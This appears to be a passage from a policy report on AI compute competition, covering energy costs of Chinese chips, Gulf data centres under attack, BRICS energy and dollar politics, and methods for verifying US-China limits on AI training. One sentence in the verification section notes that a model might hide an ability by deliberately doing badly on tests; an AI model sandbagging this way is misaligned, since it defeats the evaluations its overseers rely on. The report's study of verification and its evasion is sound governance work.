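Chinese chips generally need more electricity than American chips to do the same work. Nvidia's H200 draws up to 700 watts to do about 990 trillion operations a second, or about 0.7 joules per trillion operations. If a Chinese chip needed three times as much energy per operation, a Chinese company would need three gigawatts to do the work an American company does with one.

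The two extra gigawatts would use 17.5 terawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $910 million at 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, EIA's forecast of the average American wholesale price in 2026. The extra bill would be about $460 million if the Chinese chips needed twice as much electricity and $1.8 billion if they needed five times as much. These sums are large but well below the $6 billion a year for the site itself, and a government that wanted the compute badly enough could pay them. China could also supply the power easily, since it added more than 400 gigawatts of capacity in a year.

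Free electricity would make Huawei's chips cheaper to run, but it would not give China more chips. Huawei would still produce only about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia, by Epoch AI's estimate.

Electricity does help China get more from the chips it can obtain. Its companies can run old, inefficient chips for longer, or link large numbers of weak chips into a single system, with less concern about the electricity bill. Zhipu's one-gigawatt data centre, which uses only Chinese chips, suggests that some companies already find this worthwhile.

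Electricity could begin to affect who leads around 2030 if Chinese factories produced many more chips. Chinese companies might then switch on new data centres quickly while American companies were still waiting for grid connections, with some of their chips unused in warehouses.

### American AI in a BRICS country

American companies have also looked for power abroad, and one of their largest foreign projects is in the United Arab Emirates, a BRICS member. During Trump's visit in 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with Stargate UAE as its first phase. The Emirati company G42 leads the project with American partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. The campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

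The UAE, a BRICS member, agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for American chips. It is thus using its energy and money to expand American compute, under terms that exclude China, the largest economy in BRICS. BRICS membership has not prevented this, and China could not offer the UAE enough advanced chips to make a different choice attractive.

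War then showed that data centres in the Gulf are vulnerable to attack. After American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran in early 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf neighbours that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April the Iranian armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE and showing a map of its supposed location. The site is near an air base used by American troops.

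The Straits Times, citing six people familiar with the plans, reports that Emirati officials are rethinking the campus and will probably spread most of it across the country instead of putting five gigawatts in one place. They are also considering air defences, underground buildings and sites inside mountains. Construction of the first phase continues, with 200 megawatts due to start up in 2026, and G42 says work is going as planned. Nobody has published an estimate of what the changes would cost or how long they would take, but the arithmetic above suggests that a long delay would do more harm than the extra construction costs.

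The attacks are also relevant to the theory that fear of sabotage could restrain a race to superintelligence. They show that missiles and drones can disrupt a cloud service for months. But Iran was retaliating for airstrikes, so they are weak evidence about whether a state would start a war to stop an AI project. The UAE's plan to disperse and bury its data centres is a natural response, and it would make later sabotage harder.

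### Why dear oil did not mean dear electricity

The war also disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. About 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the strait before the crisis. Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency, which advises mainly rich oil-importing countries, called the crisis the largest energy supply shock in history.

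The crisis continued after the United States and Iran agreed to reopen the strait in June. Iran attacked tankers there, and Washington renewed its blockade of Iranian oil, according to the September edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). Later attacks hit a Saudi pipeline that bypasses the strait. Brent crude, the usual international benchmark, averaged $69 a barrel in 2025 and $114 in September 2026, and it briefly reached $131.

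This barely raised American data centres' electricity bills, because American power plants burn very little oil. Gas generates 40 per cent of the country's electricity, and the EIA expected the benchmark American gas price to average $3.48 per million British thermal units in 2026, slightly less than the year before. It expected wholesale electricity to cost 11 per cent more, mainly because of extreme weather. That would add about $45 million a year to the electricity costs of a one-gigawatt data centre. Diesel for backup generators became much more expensive, averaging $6.29 a gallon at filling stations in September, but most data centres run those generators only for tests and emergencies.

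China imports a lot of oil from the Gulf, but it too uses little of that oil to generate electricity. Countries that generate electricity from imported oil or liquefied gas are most at risk of higher power prices, and few of them are trying to build frontier AI.

A long crisis could eventually damage the Gulf's own AI plans more than the price spike does. The International Energy Agency has a scenario, which is not a forecast, in which shipping through the strait stays risky and world demand for oil from that route could fall below 2 million barrels a day by 2035. Gulf governments would then have less oil income to spend on AI, unless they found other ways to export. The UAE has coped fairly well in the short term, and EIA estimates that by August the closure was no longer reducing its oil production.

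### What BRICS energy ministers agreed

BRICS includes major oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran and the UAE, and two of the largest importers, China and India. It could in principle promise its members fuel in a crisis, but in 2026 one member was firing missiles at another. IDSA's *The BRICS 2026 Energy Ministers’ Communiqué* (2026) notes that the foreign ministers' meeting in May ended without a joint statement. Africanews' *BRICS security meeting concludes in New Delhi amid global uncertainty* (2026) reports that India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, welcomed the reopening of the strait at a security meeting the following month. The reopening came from a deal between Washington and Tehran rather than from BRICS.

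BRICS energy ministers reached a consensus in Gurugram, near New Delhi, on 25 and 26 June. The results, described in Power Line's *Common goals key deliberations at the 11th BRICS energy ministers meeting* (2026), commit members to very little.

| Subject | What the ministers agreed | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Guiding principles on smart grids and storage, and a digital centre for joint research and training | Voluntary cooperation |
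| Fuels | A joint report on hydrogen, and acceptance of cleaner fossil-fuel technology | No change to any member's fuel mix |
| Finance | A role for the New Development Bank, which the BRICS countries founded, in energy investment | No stated sum |
| Trade | More use of local currencies for energy | Encouragement only |
| Move to cleaner energy | Each country chooses its own path | Nothing new |

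The last row limits all the others. According to Outlook Business' *BRICS nations agree on strengthening cooperation in energy security infra* (2026), the ministers stressed respect for national circumstances and priorities, so a member could ignore the shared principles without breaking any promise. IDSA also questions whether competing interests will limit what the group can deliver. Neither IDSA nor Power Line describes a joint nuclear project, although Russia and China both build reactors abroad and nuclear plants would suit data centres, which run day and night.

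The leaders took up energy again in the New Delhi Declaration that September. Down To Earth's *BRICS 2026* (2026) lists critical minerals and the shift to cleaner energy among its main themes, but says the summit "was not about one big breakthrough". BRICS could affect AI most directly through minerals, which chipmakers and grid builders both need. But China dominates refining, and the declaration gives India and Brazil no enforceable claim on Chinese supplies.

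The ministers also treated AI mainly as a tool for running power systems. Their officials held a seminar on its use in the energy sector. Software that predicts demand or balances solar power could make grids more reliable, and over a decade, better grids and cheap loans might help poorer members such as Ethiopia host data centres. Better grids and loans would not change who builds frontier models in the next few years, because those countries would still need the chips, and a single one-gigawatt site costs about $30 billion.

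BRICS does not act as an energy bloc in AI. Chinese planners and companies built China's spare electricity capacity, and the Emirati government negotiated its own deal with Washington. Members' interests also conflict, because oil exporters gain from high prices and importers lose. Governments that want data centres compete for the same investors and chips, so each has reason to keep its cheapest power for projects at home.

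## Do BRICS moves away from the dollar affect AI?

BRICS governments have spent more than a decade looking for ways to trade with one another without US dollars. If they succeeded on a large scale, American companies might pay more to borrow for data centres, and Washington might lose some of its power to punish companies that break its rules. So far, BRICS has moved little money out of the dollar, and most of the links to AI are conjecture.

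### What the dollar gives the United States

A reserve currency is one that central banks hold in large amounts to pay for imports, repay foreign debts or support their own currency in a crisis. They keep most of this money in safe assets such as government bonds. Bursa's *The US dollar continues to dominate central bank foreign exchange reserves* attributes the dollar's lead to the size of the American economy, the depth of the market in US government bonds and the dollar's central role in trade.

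Foreign demand for US government bonds lets the government borrow more cheaply. American companies can also borrow more cheaply as a result, because lenders usually set a company's interest rate by adding a margin to the government's.

The dollar also gives Washington power over payments. A Brazilian bank usually sends dollars to an Indonesian one through accounts at large banks in New York, and the US government can order those banks to refuse the payment. A foreign bank that loses access to dollars can no longer serve most international customers. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, which showed other governments that the issuers of reserve currencies can freeze another country's holdings.

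De-dollarisation can mean that central banks hold fewer dollars, which might make it more expensive for the United States to borrow. It can also mean that companies pay for trade in other currencies, which would give Washington less control over payments.

### How much has changed

| Measure | Dollar | Renminbi |
|---|---|---|
| Share of central banks' foreign-exchange reserves, second quarter of 2026 | 56.7% | About 2% |
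| Share of currency trades with this currency on one side, April 2025 | 89.2% | 8.5% |

The first row comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the second from the Bank for International Settlements, which surveys currency markets every three years. Every trade involves two currencies, so the shares in the second row add up to 200 per cent across all currencies.

The dollar's share of foreign reserves was around 65 per cent a decade ago. It fell from 57.18 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 56.70 per cent in the second, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). The fall was equivalent to about $63 billion out of total reserves of $13.22 trillion. Central Banking's *Dollar’s share of foreign reserves fell slightly in Q2* (2026) attributes it to a rise in euro holdings. The share had risen from 56.4 to 57.1 per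 cent in the first quarter, when the war with Iran began, according to Econbrowser's *US Dollar Reserves, US-Iran War +1 Month*, so it ended June roughly where it had started the year.

Small changes like these may occur without any central bank selling dollars. *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter* (Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz, 2025) explains that exchange rates alone can change the shares, because the IMF measures all reserves in dollars. Suppose a central bank holds $60 billion in dollars and $40 billion worth of euros, and sells neither. If the euro rises by 10 per cent against the dollar, the euros are worth $44 billion and the dollar's share falls from 60 to 57.7 per cent.

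Reserves are also only part of what governments own abroad. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026), Brad Setser and Alex Etra argue that governments have shifted dollars from central banks to state banks, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds. China's banks report $3.3 trillion in gross foreign assets, almost as much as its central bank holds. About 70 per cent of Chinese commercial banks' offshore foreign-currency assets are in dollars, compared with 55 per cent of China's official reserves in 2019, the last year for which it disclosed the share. China's state therefore still depends heavily on the dollar, even though BRICS is supposed to be moving away from it.

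In a World Gold Council survey of 76 central banks, 74 per cent expected the dollar's share of reserves to be lower in five years, EconoTimes reports. Central bankers are considering gold, emerging-market assets and shares as alternatives, according to *Working group minutes* (Hinge, 2026). However, the World Gold Council promotes gold, and expectations about the world's reserves don't show that these banks plan to sell their own dollars.

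### What BRICS has built

BRICS has not adopted a common currency. In *Whatever happened to Brics common currency* (2025), Duvvuri Subbarao, a former governor of India's central bank, wrote after the Rio summit that the idea had quietly given way to trade in members' own currencies. Socialist Project's *The BRICS and De-Dollarisation* describes Brazil's President Lula as isolated in wanting a common currency, while China, India, Russia and South Africa prefer national strategies. India has stressed that BRICS is not trying to create a rival to the dollar, according to Chatham House's *The India–China reset will continue at the BRICS summit* (2026).

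Local-currency settlement is much simpler. An Indian company that buys Russian oil can pay in rupees, and the seller can spend them on Indian goods. This works well only if trade is roughly balanced. Russia sold India far more than it bought after 2022, and in 2023 its foreign minister complained that Russia had billions of rupees in Indian banks that it could not use. A seller paid in dollars can spend them almost anywhere. India's central bank therefore runs its rupee system alongside payment in freely convertible currencies.

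BRICS governments also want to connect their payment systems to make transfers between members faster and cheaper. At Kazan in 2024, the leaders agreed to study BRICS Clear, a voluntary system for settling trades and recording who owns securities (Rediff, *BRICS Boost Trade, Financial Settlement in Local Currencies*). Digital Watch reported that by the 2025 Rio summit, the wider payments project was still stuck after a decade of talks. On 10 September 2026, finance ministers and central bank governors said their Payment Task Force was still studying how to connect payment and messaging channels (Mondal, 2026, *BRICS builds momentum for local currencies*).

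India's central bank had proposed a more ambitious link between members' official digital currencies. Such a currency is electronic money issued by a central bank, so its holders are not exposed to the failure of a commercial bank. With a link, an Indian importer could pay in digital rupees and a Chinese exporter could receive digital renminbi, without either needing a dollar account. The members would still have to agree on exchange rates, who checks for fraud and what happens when one country accumulates too much of another's money. Asialink's *The BRICS at 20* listed the idea among the subjects for the New Delhi summit.

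BRICS leaders backed local-currency transfers in the New Delhi Declaration and criticised "indiscriminate" tariffs and sanctions without naming a country (Hindustan Times, *BRICS backs local currency transfers, flags ‘indiscriminate’ tariffs and sanctions*, 2026). But they included no concrete plan for connecting payment systems or digital currencies, despite India's efforts (राज, 2026, in the Hindi edition of *Business Standard*). Two weeks later, a senior Indian finance official was still encouraging the task force to find practical solutions and warning against a "one-size-fits-all" approach (BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform, *India advances BRICS payment talks, local currency settlements*). Analysts quoted in The Star's *Brics leaders act to hedge* (2026) see a hedge against the dollar rather than a revolt, which fits this record.

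The New Development Bank has made more progress, because it already lends, partly in members' own currencies. It attaches no political conditions to its infrastructure loans, according to Asialink. BRICS finance chiefs have also backed a fund at the bank that would guarantee other lenders' loans, with the first trials due in 2026 (Outlook Business' *BRICS Denounces US Tariffs as ‘Illegal and Destabilising,’ Vows WTO‑Based Opposition*). Private lenders are willing to charge less for a guaranteed loan because someone else will repay them if the borrower can't.

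The American economist Jeffrey Sachs urged the New Development Bank at its annual meeting in May 2026 to help build a "digital technology stack" and support alternative payment systems, according to SUFE's *New Development Bank 11th Annual Meeting in Moscow Charted Course*. But the bank approved only about $40 billion of loans in its first decade, enough for one gigawatt-scale AI site.

### What China is doing by itself

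China's payment projects are further along, and commentators often attribute them to BRICS. The Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which China's central bank launched in 2015, settles renminbi payments for banks around the world. mBridge lets central banks exchange official digital currencies directly. Its members are China, Hong Kong, Thailand, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so most BRICS countries, including India, Brazil and Russia, are not in it. The Bank for International Settlements helped develop mBridge but left in 2024, and its head said the project had not been built for BRICS.

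CIPS and mBridge could help China withstand American sanctions, but they do not make the renminbi a substitute for the dollar. Beijing limits how much money can cross its borders, so a foreign central bank can't be sure it could sell renminbi assets and take the proceeds out in a crisis. The Atlantic Council's *The IMF’s boost to China’s currency is costing the world* (2026) argues that these controls help explain why the renminbi has not become the global currency many expected. If Beijing removed the controls, savers might move money abroad, leaving the state with less to direct towards favoured industries such as chips.

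### Trump's threats

In November 2024, before he returned to office, Trump threatened BRICS countries with 100 per cent tariffs if they created a currency or backed another one to replace the dollar. In July 2025 he threatened an extra 10 per cent tariff on countries that supported what he called the group's "anti-American" policies. Chatham House links that threat to talk of de-dollarisation. Later that month, according to Magzter, he separately threatened 100 per cent tariffs on Russia and penalties for countries that bought its oil.

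Subbarao thought the prospect of tariffs might make it hard for BRICS to expand even local-currency trade. India has been cautious, though it has another reason to be, since any BRICS currency would probably give China a large role.

### Would AI companies pay more to borrow?

The best-known economic argument is that a weaker dollar would make capital more expensive. Economists have long held that the United States borrows cheaply because foreigners want to hold dollars, so less demand should raise interest rates. American technology companies spend roughly $650 billion a year on AI, mostly on data centres and chips. If their borrowing costs rose by half a percentage point, the extra interest would be:

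- **One year's spending, half of it borrowed:** $1.6 billion a year.
- **One year's spending, all of it borrowed:** $3.25 billion a year.
- **Five years' spending at the same pace, all of it borrowed:** $16.25 billion a year.

Even the last figure is only 2.5 per cent of what the companies spend each year, and it greatly overstates the likely cost because they pay for much of their building from profits. For a single $30 billion data centre, half a percentage point would add at most $150 million a year. An idle site costs its owner $500 million a month, so a nine-day wait for a grid connection would also cost about $150 million.

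The half-point rise is also an assumption, and nobody has shown that BRICS has raised American interest rates. US government deficits and Federal Reserve decisions affect rates more directly. A sudden loss of confidence in the dollar would be far more serious. A three-point rise would cost up to $19.5 billion a year in interest on one year's spending, and frightened investors might refuse to lend to newer AI companies at any reasonable rate. But American policy is more likely to cause such a crisis than a BRICS payments link is.

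Chinese AI companies would bear less of the direct cost because they can borrow in renminbi. This advantage would be small while they can't buy enough chips, and a US financial crisis would probably hurt Chinese exporters too.

### Foreign money in American technology shares

Foreign investors held roughly $17 trillion of American shares in mid-2024, while foreign central banks held about $7.5 trillion in dollar reserves. If those investors sold because they distrusted the dollar, share prices would fall and AI companies would have to sell larger stakes to raise the same sum.

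OpenAI, for example, was seeking $30 billion in September, about 2.1 per cent of its $1.4 trillion valuation. If its valuation fell by 10 per cent, it would have to sell about 2.4 per cent of the company to raise the same amount. Existing shareholders would dislike that, but it would be unlikely to stop the company from building a data centre. A crash that made investors unwilling to buy shares at all would be much worse, especially for companies that are not yet profitable.

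However, a central bank that reduces its dollar holdings may not reduce demand for American shares. Central banks mostly own bonds, and a country's pension fund may be buying American shares while its central bank sells dollars. Japan's government pension fund keeps about 65 per cent of its foreign shares in the United States, according to Setser and Etra. Some central banks are considering shares to diversify, so a bank that sold US government bonds might even buy Nvidia shares.

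The Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a London research group, surveyed 90 central banks and public funds with about $10 trillion in total. For the first time, more central banks planned to cut their dollar holdings over the coming decade than to increase them, because of political risk. But *Yuan viewed as effective portfolio diversification means* (Chu, 2026), in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, reports that the institutions also rated the United States and China as the most attractive markets, partly because of the AI boom. AI may therefore support the dollar more than the dollar's reserve role supports AI. If so, a fall in AI shares could weaken the dollar without any action by BRICS.

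### Oil priced in dollars

Oil exporters supply some of the foreign money in American AI. They usually price and sell oil in dollars, then invest part of their income abroad. Setser and Etra note that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund has almost as many foreign assets as the country's central bank. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was among the first backers of OpenAI's Stargate project. Some commentators fear that this funding would end if Gulf states sold their oil for renminbi.

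The fear comes from confusing the currency sellers are paid in with the currency they save in. A Saudi seller who receives renminbi can exchange them for dollars the same day. China imports about 11 million barrels of oil a day, which would cost about $277 billion a year at the 2025 average price of $69. Currency markets trade more than $9 trillion a day, so they could easily absorb a full year of those payments.

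How Gulf governments invest their savings matters more for AI than which currency they sell oil in. Saudi Arabia and the UAE peg their currencies to the dollar and need dollars to maintain the pegs. They also want American chips, and investing in the United States helps them get both. Their income depends much more on the oil price, and on whether tankers can leave the Gulf, than on which currency customers pay in. Selling oil for renminbi would noticeably affect AI only if the exporters also kept the money in China, which Beijing's capital controls discourage.

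### Sanctions and chip rules

BRICS governments most often give sanctions as their reason for avoiding the dollar. In New Delhi, the leaders condemned unilateral sanctions that break international law, according to The Pioneer's *BRICS challenges tariff barriers, sets cooperation agenda across trade, technology and health* (2026). Russian President Vladimir Putin used the Rio summit to argue for an independent settlement system, as TV BRICS's *BRICS leaders adopt declaration at 17th summit* reports. Russia has the strongest motive of any member because it has lost access to much of its reserves.

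American control over dollar payments helped to start the US restrictions on Huawei, which now makes China's main alternative to Nvidia's chips. In 2018 Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request. American prosecutors alleged that she had misled HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran, causing the bank to move dollars through the United States in breach of sanctions. The Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, partly because of the charges. Meng admitted in 2021 that she had made untrue statements to the bank, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

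Washington can enforce its chip controls without the dollar, because a chip sale by Nvidia would still need a licence if the buyer paid in renminbi. Dollar payments mainly help Washington investigate and apply pressure. A bank that knowingly finances an illegal export can itself break American law, so banks have reason to ask what a customer is buying. Some banks paused loans for data centres after the November rule on remote access.

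A trader in Singapore could buy servers for dollars and resell them in Shanghai for renminbi through CIPS, China's cross-border payment system. American investigators could trace the first payment but might never see the second. China can already offer this without help from BRICS. Smugglers have moved billions of dollars' worth of servers into China while the dollar dominated world trade, so control over payments is not enough to stop them. Less use of the dollar would probably make enforcement somewhat harder, but nobody has measured by how much.

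### Dollar stablecoins

Dollar stablecoins are digital tokens that a private issuer promises to exchange for one dollar each. About $300 billion worth were in circulation by late 2025, mostly backed by short-term US government debt and similar assets. A shopkeeper in Brazil can hold them on a phone without an American bank account. Stablecoins therefore spread the use of the dollar while BRICS governments are trying to reduce it.

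US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that stablecoins will strengthen the dollar and increase demand for US government debt. That could offset some selling by central banks, but the stablecoin market is only about 4 per cent as large as central banks' dollar reserves. The benefit to AI companies would be smaller still, because stablecoin issuers buy mainly short-term government debt and data-centre builders need long-term loans.

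Stablecoins could also weaken the control over payments that Washington gets from the dollar. People can send them to each other without a bank, which might help chip smugglers. The main issuers can freeze stablecoins when governments ask, but they have to identify the owner first. A dollar stablecoin might therefore be more useful for evading American rules than a rupee payment through an official BRICS link, which central banks would supervise.

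### Distrust in other talks

Disputes over the dollar could make agreements about AI harder to reach. Chip controls already give Beijing a reason to distrust American proposals on AI safety, and dollar sanctions could plausibly add to that distrust, given Russian and Chinese complaints about sanctions. Trump might also treat a new BRICS payment system as an attack and respond with tariffs, which could lead China to cancel meetings on other subjects.

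The currency dispute does not appear to have stopped the United States and China from reaching an agreement on AI in 2026. Xi attended the BRICS summit in New Delhi, where leaders endorsed local currencies and criticised sanctions. Eleven days after they adopted their declaration, he arrived in the United States for the visit that produced the AI incident channel. However, the declaration contained nothing that threatened the dollar, so the agreement is weak evidence that AI talks would survive a more serious currency dispute.

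When China chairs BRICS in 2027, it could press members to join CIPS or mBridge, which already work, instead of waiting for a system that all eleven design together. According to Chatham House, Beijing treats BRICS as a geopolitical project, while India and Brazil see it mainly as an economic one. India would probably resist, and any member could refuse to endorse the plan. Beijing would also have to weigh a few more renminbi payments against the risk of new American tariffs and a breakdown in talks on chips and AI.

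## Could an agreement between rivals be checked?

Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to limit its AI development unless it can tell whether the other is doing the same. The limits they could agree to therefore depend on verification, the technical and legal means by which one party checks that another is complying.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, found that countries could already check a deal to pool chips or money for a joint project. They could not yet check rules about what data centres compute, such as a limit on training, but Harack and colleagues expect that five years of serious effort would make this possible. They are much less hopeful about checking AI in weapons, which is a problem for the pledge Trump and Xi made in November to keep humans involved in military decisions.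 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would need to know where the chips are, what they are running, how large each training run is and what the finished model can do.

### Where the chips are

Inspectors would start with chips because chips are harder to hide than code or data, which anyone can copy in minutes. Each advanced chip would get an identity number at the factory, and a register would record every later sale and move. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this is feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. But Huawei and SMIC also make AI chips in China, so a complete register would need inspectors in Chinese factories too.

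Owners would have to declare the millions of chips already in use, and inspectors would have to look for any undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15 per cent of the total in specific buildings. Further tracing might still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies can probably do better.

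Inspectors could check a registered chip's location without visiting it. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, therefore can't reply to a Singapore server in less than 25 milliseconds, while a chip in Singapore can reply much sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Developers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026).

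The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of location check on advanced chips. In March 2026, the American chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

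Location checks would be much less useful against a determined cheat. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could send the reply from another machine, and a chip that nobody connects to the internet won't reply at all. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* objects that the bill doesn't say what officials should do if users fake the signals. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reports that the customer installs Nvidia's own monitoring software, so a smuggler could leave it out.

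### What the chips are doing

An inspector can count the chips in a data centre but can't see what they are computing. Electricity use gives a rough idea, since large training runs draw a lot of power for weeks. But so do climate simulations, and Ansari found no published study of how often power data would raise a false alarm. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

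Harack and colleagues describe a more reliable method, which would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer declares a training run, including its code and data.
2. Devices on the cables between the chips record the traffic and compute a "cryptographic commitment" to it. This is a short string that would change if anyone altered the data, but that doesn't reveal the data.
3. Inspectors choose parts of the run at random.
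4. The developer sends the real data for those parts, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard.
5. Software there confirms that the data match the commitments, repeats the calculation and reports only whether the developer told the truth.

Inspectors could check a random sample of the run instead of repeating all of it. If a developer had falsified 1 per cent of the record, checking 300 random pieces would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false piece (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This assumes that each check is perfect. In practice, the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors would have to allow small discrepancies, which a cheat might exploit.

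The same records would show how large the run was. Inspectors could also compare the declared work with what the data centre could have done. If a site has 32,000 chips running at full power and the declared work needs only 20,000, its owner would have to explain the other 12,000.

Inspectors could test a finished model inside the neutral data centre to find out what it can do. They would have to keep the questions secret, and a model might still hide an ability by deliberately doing badly. That is partly why researchers usually discuss limits on training size instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses training size as a stand-in because AI safety is not yet well enough understood to check a developer's argument that its model is safe. The stand-in is imperfect, and Ansari lists ways around a size limit, such as copying abilities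 from a larger model or giving a small one more computing time for each answer.

People could reveal violations of any of these rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks, three of which rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and spies. The other three are features built into chips, devices on network cables, and sensors that measure things such as power use. If each layer had only a 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, and the layers were independent, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 88 per cent. They would not be fully independent, though, because a government that silenced its engineers would probably also tamper with its power meters.

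### What exists now and what would take years

| Method | What it can show | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Number and type of chips | Usable now |
| Satellite images and regional power data | Large undeclared sites | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation | Usable now, but effectiveness unknown |
| Chip register and timed location checks | Where declared chips are | Needs engineering work but no new science |
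| Devices on network cables | What the chips run | Needs development and testing |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Content and size of a run | Needs research |
| Operation counters that chip owners can't alter | Size of a run | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |

If chipmakers began work on tamper-resistant counters at the end of 2026, most data centres would not have them until some time between 2032 and 2034. Amodei expects the critical period for AI to end by 2030, so an agreement covering that period would have to rely on other ways to check compliance.

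Network devices look more promising, partly because operators could attach them to existing chips. Harack and colleagues think companies could build and install such devices in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and expect that cheaters could evade both network devices and chip-based checks until researchers make substantial progress. Both groups may be right, since building a device is much quicker than showing that a hostile government can't fool it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only a schematic design for one such device.

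Network devices are also easier for both countries to trust. Nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so Beijing would have to trust Nvidia that a counter built into the chip did nothing else. Chinese officials have already accused Nvidia of selling chips with security risks. A network device can use older, simpler chips, which the two countries could make together.

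In November 2026, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026). They too concluded that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. Their collaboration is encouraging because each government is more likely to trust methods that its own experts helped design.

### How large a site would a cheat need?

Suppose an agreement banned training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, and a government secretly tried to complete one in 90 days:

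- **Useful speed of each chip:** 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of the maximum for Nvidia's H200.
- **Operations per chip in 90 days:** 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.776 million seconds = 3.1 × 10²¹.
- **Chips needed:** 10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) = about 32,000.
- **Power needed, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip:** about 45 megawatts.

Outsiders would probably find such a site if nobody hid it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, although their estimate relies on a single analysis. A 10-megawatt site could fit into 2,000 square metres, but it would need cooling equipment rarely seen on a building that small. A site with 1,000 chips could use the kind of coolers found on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips would fit in a shipping container.

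If training methods became ten times as efficient, the government could build an equally capable model with 10²⁵ operations, using about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts. Satellites might miss the site, and the run would no longer break the rule. To keep banning models this capable, the parties would have to lower the limit to 10²⁵ operations and find sites a tenth as large.

MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, the site's power demand would fall from 45 to 10 megawatts in about 16 months and to 4.5 megawatts in about 25.

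| Limit on training | Chips for a 90-day run at the limit | Power | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 320,000 | 450 megawatts | Two of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare |
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | Example above |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | One of the proposals they compare |
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 | 0.45 megawatts | MIRI's draft treaty |

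A low limit covers more of the dangerous models but is harder to police. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Visiting every site in the larger group would take an enormous staff of inspectors. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues want anyone with more than 16 H100 chips to keep them in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

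A government could also cheat by using a smaller site for longer. About 7,100 chips, drawing 10 megawatts, could finish the 10²⁶ run in 13 months. Or the government could divide the original 32,000 chips among ten sites of 4.5 megawatts each. Harack and colleagues assume that this split would lose little efficiency. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though frontier models are far larger.

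A government could instead try to hide one large site, for example underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. But at the $30 billion per gigawatt reported for Stargate UAE, a 45-megawatt site would cost more than $1 billion. Suppliers, builders and engineers would know about it, so whistleblowers or spies might expose it even if satellites missed it.

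Governments could also try to slow the improvements in efficiency by limiting research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such limits, including search warrants and reviews of training code, though some are not ready to use. Checking research would also be more intrusive than counting chips, because a valuable idea may need only a few people and a small experiment. A limit on training would therefore be easiest to police if governments adopted it while dangerous models still needed large sites, and then lowered it regularly.

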